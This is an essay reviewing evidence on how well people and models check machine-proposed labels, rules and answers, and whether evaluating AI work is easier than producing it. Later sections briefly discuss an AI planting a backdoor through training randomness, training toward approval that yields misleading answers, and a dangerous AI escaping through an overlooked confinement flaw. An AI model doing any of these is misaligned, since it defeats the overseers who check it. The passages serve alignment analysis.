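A large language model can write dozens of rules from a description of the task, without a seed or a search, but some will be wrong. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) describes a model-written rule that labelled a text message as genuine if it contained any of ten words, including "sorry", "home", "call" and "message". A hurried checker might well accept this rule, but "call" and "message" are common in spam. The program RuleCleaner corrected the rule using a few labelled messages, and similar repairs improved the combined labels on eight of nine datasets.

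Labelled examples can therefore do some of the checker's work. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes EXPONA, a system that gets some of its rules from a language model. It checks rules only against a small labelled set and discards those that do badly. On a set of medical papers, its 772 rules gave labels with an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for an earlier system's 6,241 rules. On another dataset, doubling the number of rules per category from 20 to 40 increased coverage but made the labels worse, so a person or program that only ever adds plausible rules can do harm. On the medical papers, however, a classifier trained directly on the small labelled set scored 0.806, the same as EXPONA's final classifier, so the rules added nothing there.

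Automatic filters have trouble with rules that match few labelled examples. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) had a language model write rules for finding personal information in court decisions, and tested them on labelled passages they had held back. One rule, for quantities, matched two of these passages and was right both times. This is weak evidence, because the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the rule's precision is about 34%, compared with 89% for a rule that is right 95 times out of 100.

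The researchers read the rule and noticed that it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. They wrote one sentence telling the model never to match that pattern, and the F1 score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. The model took 92 seconds to revise the rules, not counting the time the researchers spent finding the problem. Comments on two other rules raised scores by 3.4 and 0.6 points, about as much as the results vary from run to run. Correcting the rule was more useful here than rejecting it, which would have removed the mistake but left no working rule for quantities.

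*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of people working with such suggestions. In its system, a language model suggests rules and labels, and people accept or correct them. Nine people used it on 370 restaurant reviews, while nine others labelled the reviews by hand and another nine wrote rules in code using Snorkel. The DALL group was about as accurate as the hand labellers and clearly more accurate than the Snorkel group. On 10,000 tweets, the DALL group also reached 85% accuracy faster than either of the other groups.

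DALL differs from Snorkel in several ways, including an interface that needs no code. A smaller experiment isolated the language model's effect by giving six people the full system and six the same system without the model's suggestions. The suggestions improved accuracy and saved time. This experiment comes closer to comparing checking with writing, although the model suggested labels as well as rules. All the participants had backgrounds in computer science. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of the finished labels, not how often people accepted bad suggestions.

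### When the model can label the texts itself

If a language model understands a task well enough to write the rules, it can usually label the texts too. Kovács and colleagues compared these options on 200 customer-service queries sent to a bank:

| Method | Queries answered | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the large language model directly | 100% | 98.0 |
| Small language model, no training on the task | 100% | 96.5 |
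| Simple classifier trained on labelled queries | 100% | 95.0 |
| 126 rules written by the large model | 62.5% | 75.1 |

The rules were 97.6% precise on the queries they matched, but more than a third of queries matched no rule. Keyword rules in particular miss complaints that contain no negative words. Lam and colleagues give the example of a Yelp review reporting that a business no longer serves the public, although its shopfront still indicates that it is open.

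Accepting or rejecting a rule was valuable because it saved a person from labelling hundreds of texts, but a language model can label those texts directly, without any human work. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was already about as accurate on the restaurant reviews as the people using DALL, and slightly faster. They point out that the model's labelling time grows with the number of texts, but computer time costs much less than an expert's time, and running many requests at once can shorten it.

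Rules still run much faster than the model. On the court decisions, they took 0.6 milliseconds per document, while asking the model took about 1.5 seconds. Writing the rules took 12 minutes, as long as labelling 480 documents directly with the model, so they soon save time overall on a large collection. They also did better than direct labelling on dates, case numbers and other information with a fixed format, though worse on names and places. However, small classifiers also take little compute to run, and on the bank queries they answered everything with little loss of accuracy, so efficiency alone is a weak reason to prefer rules.

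The better reason is that people can read the rules. Someone who spots a bad pattern in a rule can correct every label it affects, as the researchers did with the case numbers. With a classifier, they would have to notice the same mistake among its individual answers. Reading the 126 bank rules at 6 seconds each would take about 13 minutes, although patterns written in code would probably take longer to read than single words.

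Rules can also replace a language model for part of a task. In another test on the bank queries, Kovács and colleagues automatically generated 40 rules from 50 of the model's own answers, without any human labels. The rules matched about half of the queries, with 96% precision. A person could vet those rules and leave the remaining queries to the model. But the remaining queries are probably harder, and vetting the rules would not check the model's answers to them.

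## Mistakes people make when they check proposals

Vetting a machine's rules or answers only helps if the person doing it can spot the bad ones. The break-even formulas assumed perfect checkers, and real ones make mistakes. Let p again be the share of candidates that are right, s the chance that the checker accepts a right candidate, and f the chance of accepting a wrong one. Out of N candidates, the checker accepts psN right ones and (1 − p)fN wrong ones, so the share of accepted items that are right is

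ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right candidates (s = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2). If 90% of the candidates are right, 98% of the accepted items are right. If only 30% of the candidates are right, 67% of the accepted items are, although the checker is just as careful. If 10% of the candidates are right, about two-thirds of the accepted items are wrong, even though 10% was enough to save time when a check took a tenth as long as writing.

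False acceptances matter more here than false rejections. If 30% of proposals are right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, then 67% of the accepted proposals are right. Accepting every right proposal would raise that to only 68%, while halving the share of wrong proposals accepted would raise it to 80%.

All this assumes that nobody has trained the proposer to win approval, so its wrong candidates are not designed to be convincing. Even then, f can be surprisingly high. Before annotators checked boxes for Open Images, Kuznetsova and colleagues had them practise on boxes whose correct answers were already known. In the first round, the annotators accepted 15% of boxes that had almost no overlap with the object, and 5% to 15% of boxes with an overlap between 0.3 and 0.6, below the required 0.7. They accepted 95% of very good boxes.

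The program gave feedback after every nine boxes, showing annotators which answers were wrong and why. By the third round they accepted fewer than 4% of the poor boxes and 98% of the very good ones. If half the candidates were right, which is close to the first detector's rate, this training would raise the share of accepted boxes that are right from about 86% to 96%. This estimate is probably too high for the real work, because the practice scores left out borderline boxes with an overlap between 0.6 and 0.8.

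A single value of f can also hide large differences between kinds of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers were asked to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers, such as ones with two digits confused, and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to detect by applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

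For that last kind of error, f is 69%. With p = 0.3 and s = 0.95, checking would raise the share of right items from 30% to only 37%. Workers could compare two numbers, but many could not apply the rules. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the errors, since workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not.

### Drifting towards the suggestion

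Seeing a suggestion can change the answer a person gives. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, because people's judgements tend to move towards a value they have already seen.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured anchoring among five MIT students with months of experience marking up grammar. For every word in a sentence, the students identified which other word it depends on and how. In "she ate fish", for example, "fish" depends on "ate" as its object. Programs called parsers do this automatically, and people often correct a parser's output instead of starting from nothing.

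For each of 360 sentences, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. A third student reviewed the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth reviewed the output of another called RBG. Reviewers did not know where an analysis had come from, and they had to mark their approval of every word, which should have discouraged them from skimming. The table gives the percentage of words on which each parser's original output matched each of the three reviewed versions.

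| Reviewed version started from | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers were equally good by the first standard, but each scored six or seven points higher against a reviewed version that had started from its own output. The reviewers could have missed the parser's mistakes, or its output could have led them to good analyses they would otherwise have missed. To help tell which, the fifth student compared the versions without knowing their sources. The version that had started from a student's work was preferred in 57% to 64% of disagreements.

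The damage came mostly from errors that only one parser made. When only one parser had proposed the reviewer-approved analysis of a word's place in the sentence, judges preferred the student-based version about 80% of the time. That fell to between 52% and 58% when both parsers had proposed it. Running a second parser and highlighting the disagreements would therefore show reviewers where to be most suspicious.

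In a similar experiment on Czech, suggestions did no harm. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, had four annotators work on some texts from scratch and correct a parser's output on others. Accuracy was 94.5% from scratch and 95.0% with the parser, a difference well within the margin of error. The annotators also worked faster and agreed with each other more often when they started from the parser's output.

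The Czech parser's higher accuracy may explain the contrast. It had scored about 91% on similar text, so annotators had roughly half as many errors to catch as they did with the English parsers, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because the languages and grammatical schemes differ. But agreement between annotators is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because two people also agree when they accept the same wrong suggestion.

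Suggestions can sway people much more when the right answer is a matter of interpretation. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, five workers labeled the health conversations without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, and a majority of them agreed on 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. When other workers could see the suggestions, majorities assigned 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display. One label, for people who base vaccine decisions on data, was applied to 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. A researcher studying those conversations could have reached a different conclusion about what persuades people to get vaccinated.

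Unaided workers often disagreed about these labels, so nobody can say how many of the extra ones were mistakes. The effect on GPT-4's measured accuracy is clearer. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although the model hadn't changed. Measuring any model's accuracy against labels that people made by checking its output risks the same inflation.

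Expertise did not prevent this in a smaller study. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Of GPT-4's assignments, 44% matched the labels the experts gave unaided, and 71% matched the labels they gave after seeing its assignments.

A model's suggestions may bias people's labels even after the suggestions stop. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) reports that experts' labels moved towards a model's in two fields, and that the bias remained afterwards in one of them.

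*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found more resistance to a model's suggestions. Two groups of non-experts accepted about 70% of suggestions throughout the study and corrected many of the model's errors. The steady acceptance rate means they didn't grow more lenient as they got used to the model, but they may have been too lenient from the start.

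### Relying on the machine

People also tend to follow a machine's output instead of examining the evidence, because they believe the machine is reliable. This is called automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review of AI in medical scanning, describes an experiment in which readers of breast X-rays saw suggestions that researchers had sometimes made wrong on purpose. Readers were about 80% accurate when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers were right only 19.8% of the time and those with moderate experience 24.8%. Even the very experienced were right less than half the time (45.5%).

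An obvious remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 doctors and final-year medical students, who classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI system was 96% accurate, but lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the second ten, 50% on the third and 0% on the last. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before answering, while the other half answered first and could change their answer after seeing the verdict.

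Average accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's verdict did not prevent this, as people who did so were only 52% accurate in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. The unaided answers of the group that answered first had not become significantly worse over the session, so people were giving up right answers after seeing wrong advice. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

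Many of the participants had little experience, and a real system would rarely fail so completely. But the result is a reason not to rely on having people answer first as a safeguard. Answering first also requires the work that checking was meant to save, so each item in the break-even formulas now takes w + v.

In Beck and colleagues' emissions task, offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers made no real difference. Requiring people to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure made them reject fewer, as you would expect if some were avoiding the extra work. They accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. If false acceptances are the main concern, rejecting a figure should therefore be as easy as accepting it.

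The checkers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Some of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct values. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts, so a typical group of online workers may be too trusting. Warning them that the AI can make errors might help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* presents evidence that warnings led non-experts to adopt less of an AI system's bias in a simulated medical task.

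### When errors become rare

A good proposer makes few errors, and people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. Much of the evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for a particular letter or for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review this research in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and write that people can miss 30% to 40% of targets when targets are rare, compared with about 10% when they are common. Most studies conclude that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target, rather than becoming less able to see it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering.

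For a checker, the rare target is a wrong candidate, and missing it is a false acceptance. Suppose a proposer improves from 50% right to 90% right, and f rises from 10% to 35% as errors become rarer. Out of 1,000 candidates:

| | Weaker proposer | Better proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidates | 500 | 100 |
| Caught by the checker | 450 | 65 |
| Accepted by mistake | 50 | 35 |

The proposer makes a fifth as many errors, but the number that get through falls by less than a third. If f had stayed at 10%, only ten would have got through. The better proposer is still preferable because it leaves fewer mistakes in the data. But a checker's error rate measured while errors were common would make the checking look more reliable than it now is. Catching each error also takes about 15 checks, up from just over two.

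In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to that of a person checking a machine. Online workers searched pictures of ten letter-like shapes for a T with a centred crossbar. Most had help from a simulated AI system that drew a box around any shape it identified as the T. The researchers varied the system's accuracy from 50% to 95%. Even inaccurate systems helped, because they made the task easier whenever their output was right. But people were less likely to notice errors when the system was very accurate.

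The effect may be weaker for people who check labels than for people in many laboratory searches. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which rarity made people miss targets only when they learned after each answer whether it was right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead started to include doubtful examples of a category when clear ones became scarce. Annotators seldom get immediate feedback, so someone who sees few bad candidates might start to reject borderline good ones rather than miss bad ones.

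### What nobody proposed

The formula for accepted items leaves out everything that the proposer missed. If the proposer finds a share r of the correct items and the checker accepts a share s of those, the finished dataset contains a share rs of the correct items. With r = 0.8 and s = 0.95, that is 76%, and even a perfect checker could not raise it above 80%.

The Open Images dataset was much less complete where people only judged proposals than where they had to look for omissions. Programs proposed names for the objects in each photograph, such as "guitar", and people accepted or rejected them. When two experts searched 100 photographs for objects without labels, they found that the accepted labels covered only 43% of the kinds of object present, or 59% after leaving out objects that were tiny or mostly hidden. The boxes around objects that did have labels were much more complete, because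 Kuznetsova and colleagues asked annotators to draw any that were missing. An expert who reviewed more than 26,000 boxes put their coverage at 98.2%.

A checker can add what is missing, but a list of suggestions makes this less likely. In an earlier stage of their study, Choi and colleagues had the four experts list topics from the interviews. Two of them started from 22 topics suggested by GPT-4, and mostly merged or deleted entries. They ended with 12 topics, while the two who worked unaided had 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. GPT-4 had completely missed five of these, including policing and surveillance. Another of the five, civil society advocacy, applied to 16% of the material. Each expert had read a different interview, which may explain some of the difference between the pairs.

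Matzen and colleagues also found that people were much worse at noticing a T the system had left unmarked than at noticing a box around the wrong shape. A box shows the checker where to look, but to find an unmarked T the checker has to search the whole picture, which is the work the system was supposed to save.

People who work without suggestions also leave things out. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what more than 10,000 short texts reveal about the speaker. They saw a language model's labels only after giving their own, and an expert later reviewed a set of disagreements. The model found some labels the annotators had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for someone who remarks in Italian that a dish doesn't look vegetarian. It improved the labels by supplying a second set of answers instead of a first draft. This method protects against omissions by either side but doesn't save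 the annotators any time.

### What the safeguards cost

Planting items with known answers among the real ones can keep checkers alert. Airports do this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies for missing rare targets, only one improved detection. It used bursts in which targets were frequent and searchers got feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

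In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target, with or without 50 extra displays scattered among them. The extra displays always contained a target and came with feedback. They helped people find more of the real targets without causing more false alarms, but people had to search a fifth more displays and took about 8% longer to decide that an ordinary one had no target. The benefit was largest for targets like the planted ones. Errors planted in AI output would therefore have to resemble the AI's real errors, including any that nobody has noticed yet.

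Planted errors also measure f, but not very precisely when there are few of them. If a checker accepts 10 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%.

A second checker can catch what the first one missed, and this takes the least time if the second person reviews only what the first accepted. Suppose 30% of candidates are right, and each person accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The first person then accepts 42.5% of candidates, so the second check adds 42.5% to the checking time. If the two people's errors are independent, 91% of the items that pass both checks are right, up from 67% after one check. But the two checks together wrongly reject nearly 10% of the right candidates, instead of 5%.

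Checkers' errors are often not independent. In an expert's review of Open Images, 86% of the boxes labelled "bidet" were wrong because annotators had confused bidets with toilets, which Kuznetsova and colleagues attribute to cultural differences. Another annotator with the same background would probably have approved the same boxes. Becker and colleagues also note that experiments disagree about whether adding a second checker reduces misses of rare targets at all.

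Showing people evidence beside a proposal can help them judge it. Mikulová and colleagues gave annotators an existing analysis of each sentence's meaning, along with a program that flagged violations of the grammar rules. Together, these raised accuracy from 95.0% to 96.6% when people corrected a parser's output, and from 94.5% to 96.8% when they worked from scratch. The flags alone did not reliably help. Annotators needed little extra time to use the evidence, but the total effort was low only because other people had already written the meaning analyses by hand.

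None of these safeguards reliably reveals anchoring, because everyone involved may have seen the same suggestion. To detect it, someone has to label a sample without seeing the suggestion. Kuznetsova and colleagues had annotators redraw 1% of the boxes produced by checking. At 7.4 seconds each, about 15,000 boxes would have taken 31 hours, compared with roughly 3,500 hours spent checking. The redrawn boxes overlapped the checked ones by 0.77 on average, while two separately drawn boxes typically overlapped by 0.87. But detectors trained on the two versions performed almost identically, so the checked boxes were good enough for training detectors.

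Relabelling a sample blind can also show where labels are least reliable. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 of 1,200 items without seeing the majority labels from paid online annotators. The expert agreed with 88.3% of those labels overall, and with 96.3% where the annotators had been unanimous.

A blind sample takes more time when the work is slow to do unaided. If checking takes a tenth as long as writing, a blind sample of 1% adds a tenth to the time needed to check everything once, and a sample of 10% doubles it. The method also needs someone who can produce a good answer without help.

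## Is judging an AI system's work easier than doing it?

If a task is too hard for people to do, they can't relabel a sample blind. They can only judge the AI's answers, so it matters whether judging is easier than doing in general or only for film reviews and photographs.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argues that in general "evaluation is easier than generation", and gives examples from several fields. Jan Leike worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He relied on this principle when he proposed building an AI system to do alignment research. Human researchers could then spend their time evaluating its work and discard whatever they couldn't evaluate rigorously.

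### From puzzles to peer review

The formal example comes from computer science. Suppose a panel has 100 switches and comes with a list of conditions such as "switch 3 is on, switch 17 is off, or switch 42 is on". Finding a setting that meets every condition could mean searching through 2^100 settings, or about 10^30. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass down the list. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and P is the class that a computer can solve quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are much easier to check than to solve.

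Leike's other examples are informal. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play. Buyers can compare two smartphones but couldn't build either. Employers spend far less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it. He argues that if those judgements were worthless, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

These examples favour the principle partly because of how they were selected. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show how common such problems are. Spectator sports are similarly limited to those that spectators can follow. Leike himself points out that where buyers can't judge a product, as with nutritional supplements, poor ones often become widespread.

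In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to whether checking is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate a great deal. Wentworth suspects that much of what people buy, even keyboards and refrigerators, is often bad in ways they never notice. Even if he is right, someone who misses a refrigerator's flaws would still find building a better one harder than judging it. Judging can be easier than doing and still not be good enough. Missing a refrigerator's flaws leads to a higher electricity bill, but the overseer of a powerful AI system may have much less room for error.

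Peer review is the example closest to the work Leike wants to automate. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours. Reviewing it takes 12 hours, for four reviews at three hours each. Yet two separate committees agreed on acceptance 77% of the time when the conference sent them the same papers.

How impressive that is depends on how often the committees would agree by chance. If each accepts a quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual rate, two committees deciding at random would agree on

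0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of them. The actual rate is well above that but a long way from 100%. It also implies that the committees split on 23% of papers. If half of those were papers that only the first committee accepted, they make up 11.5% of all papers, and so 46% of the first committee's acceptances. Nearly half of the papers that one committee let in would have failed with the other.

Reviewers can also agree and all be wrong, like the annotators who approved toilets as bidets. Two committees may both like a clearly written paper on a fashionable subject and miss the error in its proof. Leike is still justified in saying that agreement no better than chance would have counted against him, because reviewers who disagree can't all be right. To measure how well reviewers detect errors, someone would have to submit papers with known errors and count how many of the errors the reviewers found.

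Leike doesn't claim that these examples prove the point for alignment research. He adds that if such research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. This is a fair point, but human researchers know more about how they did their work than someone who only checks it, including what they tried and where they took shortcuts, and most of them aren't trying to deceive their colleagues.

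### Exceptions to the principle

Leike gives two exceptions to the principle that judging work is easier than doing it. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is yours. Turning a picture of a dog into a hash, a short string of digits that a program computes from the file, is easy, but telling whether a given string came from a picture of a dog is very hard. In both cases, the producer has something the checker lacks, such as a practised hand or the original picture.

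The producer of an answer can sometimes make it easier to check by supplying extra information with it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, and for numbers hundreds of digits long the search can be impractical. But if the producer supplies the factors, 89 and 97, anyone can check them with one multiplication.

Leike's other exceptions matter more for AI. Inputs that someone has designed to mislead a checker may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. Programs that play the board game Go better than any human have lost to simple tricks. An AI system that controlled only the random numbers used in training could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it in the training code. (Training a system to win a checker's approval can produce misleading answers without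 any such plan.)

Leike also doesn't settle how much easier evaluation is when the checker can't try things out. Programmers usually judge code partly by running it. If the code might contain a trap, they have to read it first, and Leike concedes that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw. In that case, v would exceed w in the break-even formula, so checking would lose time even if every candidate were good.

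### One flaw and no flaws

The halting problem is a cleaner counterexample. A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. It is easy to write one that halts, such as a program that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing's work in 1936 showed that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. For example, a program of a few lines can go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so deciding whether it halts would settle a conjecture that has been open since 1742.

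Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. That includes whether a program ever sends your files to a stranger.

Someone who commissions a program, however, can ask for one that obviously halts and reject the Goldbach program, so they don't need a halting test that works for every program. This works well because programs that clearly halt are plentiful and easy to write. Where clear candidates are rare, asking for clarity lowers the acceptance rate p, because a candidate must then be both good and clear. Some things may have no clear version at all. For example, nobody knows how to build a large neural network whose behaviour is obvious from reading its weights.

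Another reply is that the checker doesn't have to find the flaws. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike considers a language model that writes an entire code base containing subtle bugs that people would struggle to find. If another model points to a possible bug, people can much more easily tell whether it is real. So even when an answer as a whole is too hard to judge, people may be able to judge each specific criticism of it.

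Confirming a flaw is different from establishing that there are none, though. Suppose a program sends users files from a public folder, and F(x) means that request x makes it send a private file instead. The two claims are:

- The program has a flaw: there exists an x for which F(x) is true.
- The program is secure: for all x, F(x) is false.

A single example proves that a program has a flaw. In many file systems, "../" means "go up one folder", so a critic might report that the request "../passwords" returns the password file. Anyone can confirm this by sending the request. If the programmer then blocks requests that contain "../", a critic might find that "%2e%2e%2f", which is how web addresses can encode the same characters, gets past the block. Anyone can confirm that too. Fixing both flaws improves the program but doesn't show that there is no third way in. With 95 printable characters,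 there are about 4 × 10^39 possible requests of 20 characters, far too many to try.

The programmer could instead give the program a fixed list of public files and have it refuse any request for a file that isn't on the list. A reader can then see that no request gets a private file, provided that the list is right. A claim about all inputs can thus be easy to check if the programmer designed the program to make it so, and formal proof takes this idea further. The same claim is much harder to check for a program whose author had other priorities or wanted to hide something.

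A search that finds nothing is still some evidence. Suppose half of all programs have a flaw, and a search finds it 80% of the time when there is one. After a clean search, the chance that the program is flawed is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

A second clean search would lower this to about 4% if the two searches were independent, but a flaw that the first search missed is probably one of the harder ones to find. The 80% would also have to be measured on flaws like those in question, since a figure measured on honest mistakes is weak evidence about deliberately hidden flaws.

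Whether a partial search is good enough depends on how much harm one miss could do. Tax inspectors don't have to catch every fraud, because a moderate chance of being caught deters many people. But a single overlooked flaw in the software that confines a dangerous AI system could let the system escape.

### Models that check mathematics

Experiments on language models offer some evidence about whether checking is easier. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions to three models that were among the best at the time: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They kept 200 of the solutions. Mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps in these solutions as right or wrong, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. They marked 58% as right.

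Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues see this as reason for some optimism that a checker needn't be as capable as the system it checks.

But this comparison sets a low bar. A checker that approved every step without reading would be right about exactly the steps that were right, so its score as a checker would equal its score as a writer. Each wrong step it rejects raises the first score, and each right step it rejects lowers it. The gap between the two scores is therefore

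(wrong steps rejected − right steps rejected) / all steps.

A positive gap shows only that when the model rejected a step, it was usually justified. It could have missed most of the errors.

Weaker checkers did miss most of them. From the overall scores that Pandit and colleagues report, one can work out the acceptance rates for right and wrong steps, called s and f in the earlier formula:

| Checker | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
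|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% |

Keeping only the steps that GPT-4.1 accepted would raise the share of correct steps from 58% to 61%. GPT-5 did much better, with an average accuracy of 87% across correct and incorrect steps. Models that caught few errors also tended to be worse at solving such problems, so some ability to do the work seems to help in judging it.

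Mistakes by stronger models can also be harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 14 open models and GPT-4o answer more than 4,400 mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions with known answers, then judge one another's answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap wasn't due to the strong model failing only on harder problems. In the cases the researchers examined, weak models contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and reasoned consistently from it.

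In the earlier notation, f rose from 32% to 83%. Suppose 50% of the weak model's answers and 80% of the strong model's are right, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers from either. Keeping only the accepted answers would raise the share that are right from 50% to 75% for the weak model, and from 80% to 82% for the strong one. The strong model's accepted answers would still be right more often, but checking would add almost nothing to their accuracy. The rise in f differs from the decline in human attention when errors become rare, because here the errors themselves were harder to recognise.

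Zhou and colleagues also found that the checkers rejected more correct answers as the problems got harder. One likely reason is that they worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging. If a question has a single right answer, a checker that can solve it can always do this, so checking should never take much longer than solving. But this method doesn't help with problems the checker can't solve.

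Neither study measures how well people check. Zhou and colleagues used known answers as the standard and models as the checkers. In *Hard2Verify*, the mathematicians' own verdicts were the standard, so the study can't show how often they were wrong. It does indicate how long careful human checking takes. The annotation took more than 500 hours, or over 2.5 hours per solution, even though the annotators could consult the official solutions. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one source of the problems, get an average of 1.5 hours per problem. The 2.5 hours cover an initial marking and three rounds of review, so one person's check probably took less time than a contestant gets. But the ratio of solving time to checking time was far smaller than the 1,000 hours to 12 in peer review, perhaps because these checkers had to examine every step.

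### Judging what nobody fully understands

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a way to evaluate answers that people can no longer check in full, even against a reference answer. An answer is treated as correct if no critic can show that it is wrong. People judge only narrow claims, such as whether a counterexample contradicts a particular step. This requires a field where errors have witnesses, meaning evidence that someone can check by looking at a small part of the answer. For example, a failing test is a witness to an error in a program.

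They tried this in mathematics with eight models, which wrote 352 questions and attempted one another's. Critics could claim that the question made no sense, that an answer was wrong, or that it was too obscure to check, for example because it stated a major step without justification. If the last claim succeeded, the answer lost, which applies the idea of sending back unclear work. Other models judged the disputes, and people with postgraduate degrees in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours deciding those on which the models weren't unanimous.

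When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with a model, even one as weak as GPT-3.5, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed. This is encouraging because GPT-3.5 was far worse than most of the others at answering the questions. But the eight ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and a judge could make many mistakes and still correctly rank models that differ so much in ability. People also never saw the disputes on which the model judges agreed, so they could not have caught an error that all the model judges shared.

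The eight models also seemed to be better at critiquing mathematics than at doing it. Their critiques agreed with the judgement of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, 88% to 96% of the time, while the share of their answers that GPT-5.4 marked as correct ranged from 16% to 99%.

Marro and colleagues state explicitly that an answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. They compared pairs of answers to the same question when no critic had refuted either, and GPT-5.4 classed 160 of the 3,779 pairs (4.2%) as contradicting each other. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. The low rate among the strongest models could mean that their surviving answers are nearly always right, but it could also reflect shared mistakes, since two models that make the same mistake don't contradict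 each other.

### When producing ideas costs almost nothing

Checking can be much easier than doing and still take up all of a person's time. Suppose a piece of work takes ten hours to produce and one hour to check. Someone who does both can finish about 3.6 pieces in a 40-hour week. If a machine produces the work fast enough to keep up with them, the same person can finish 40 pieces, but they spend the whole week checking, and a faster machine would not increase their output.

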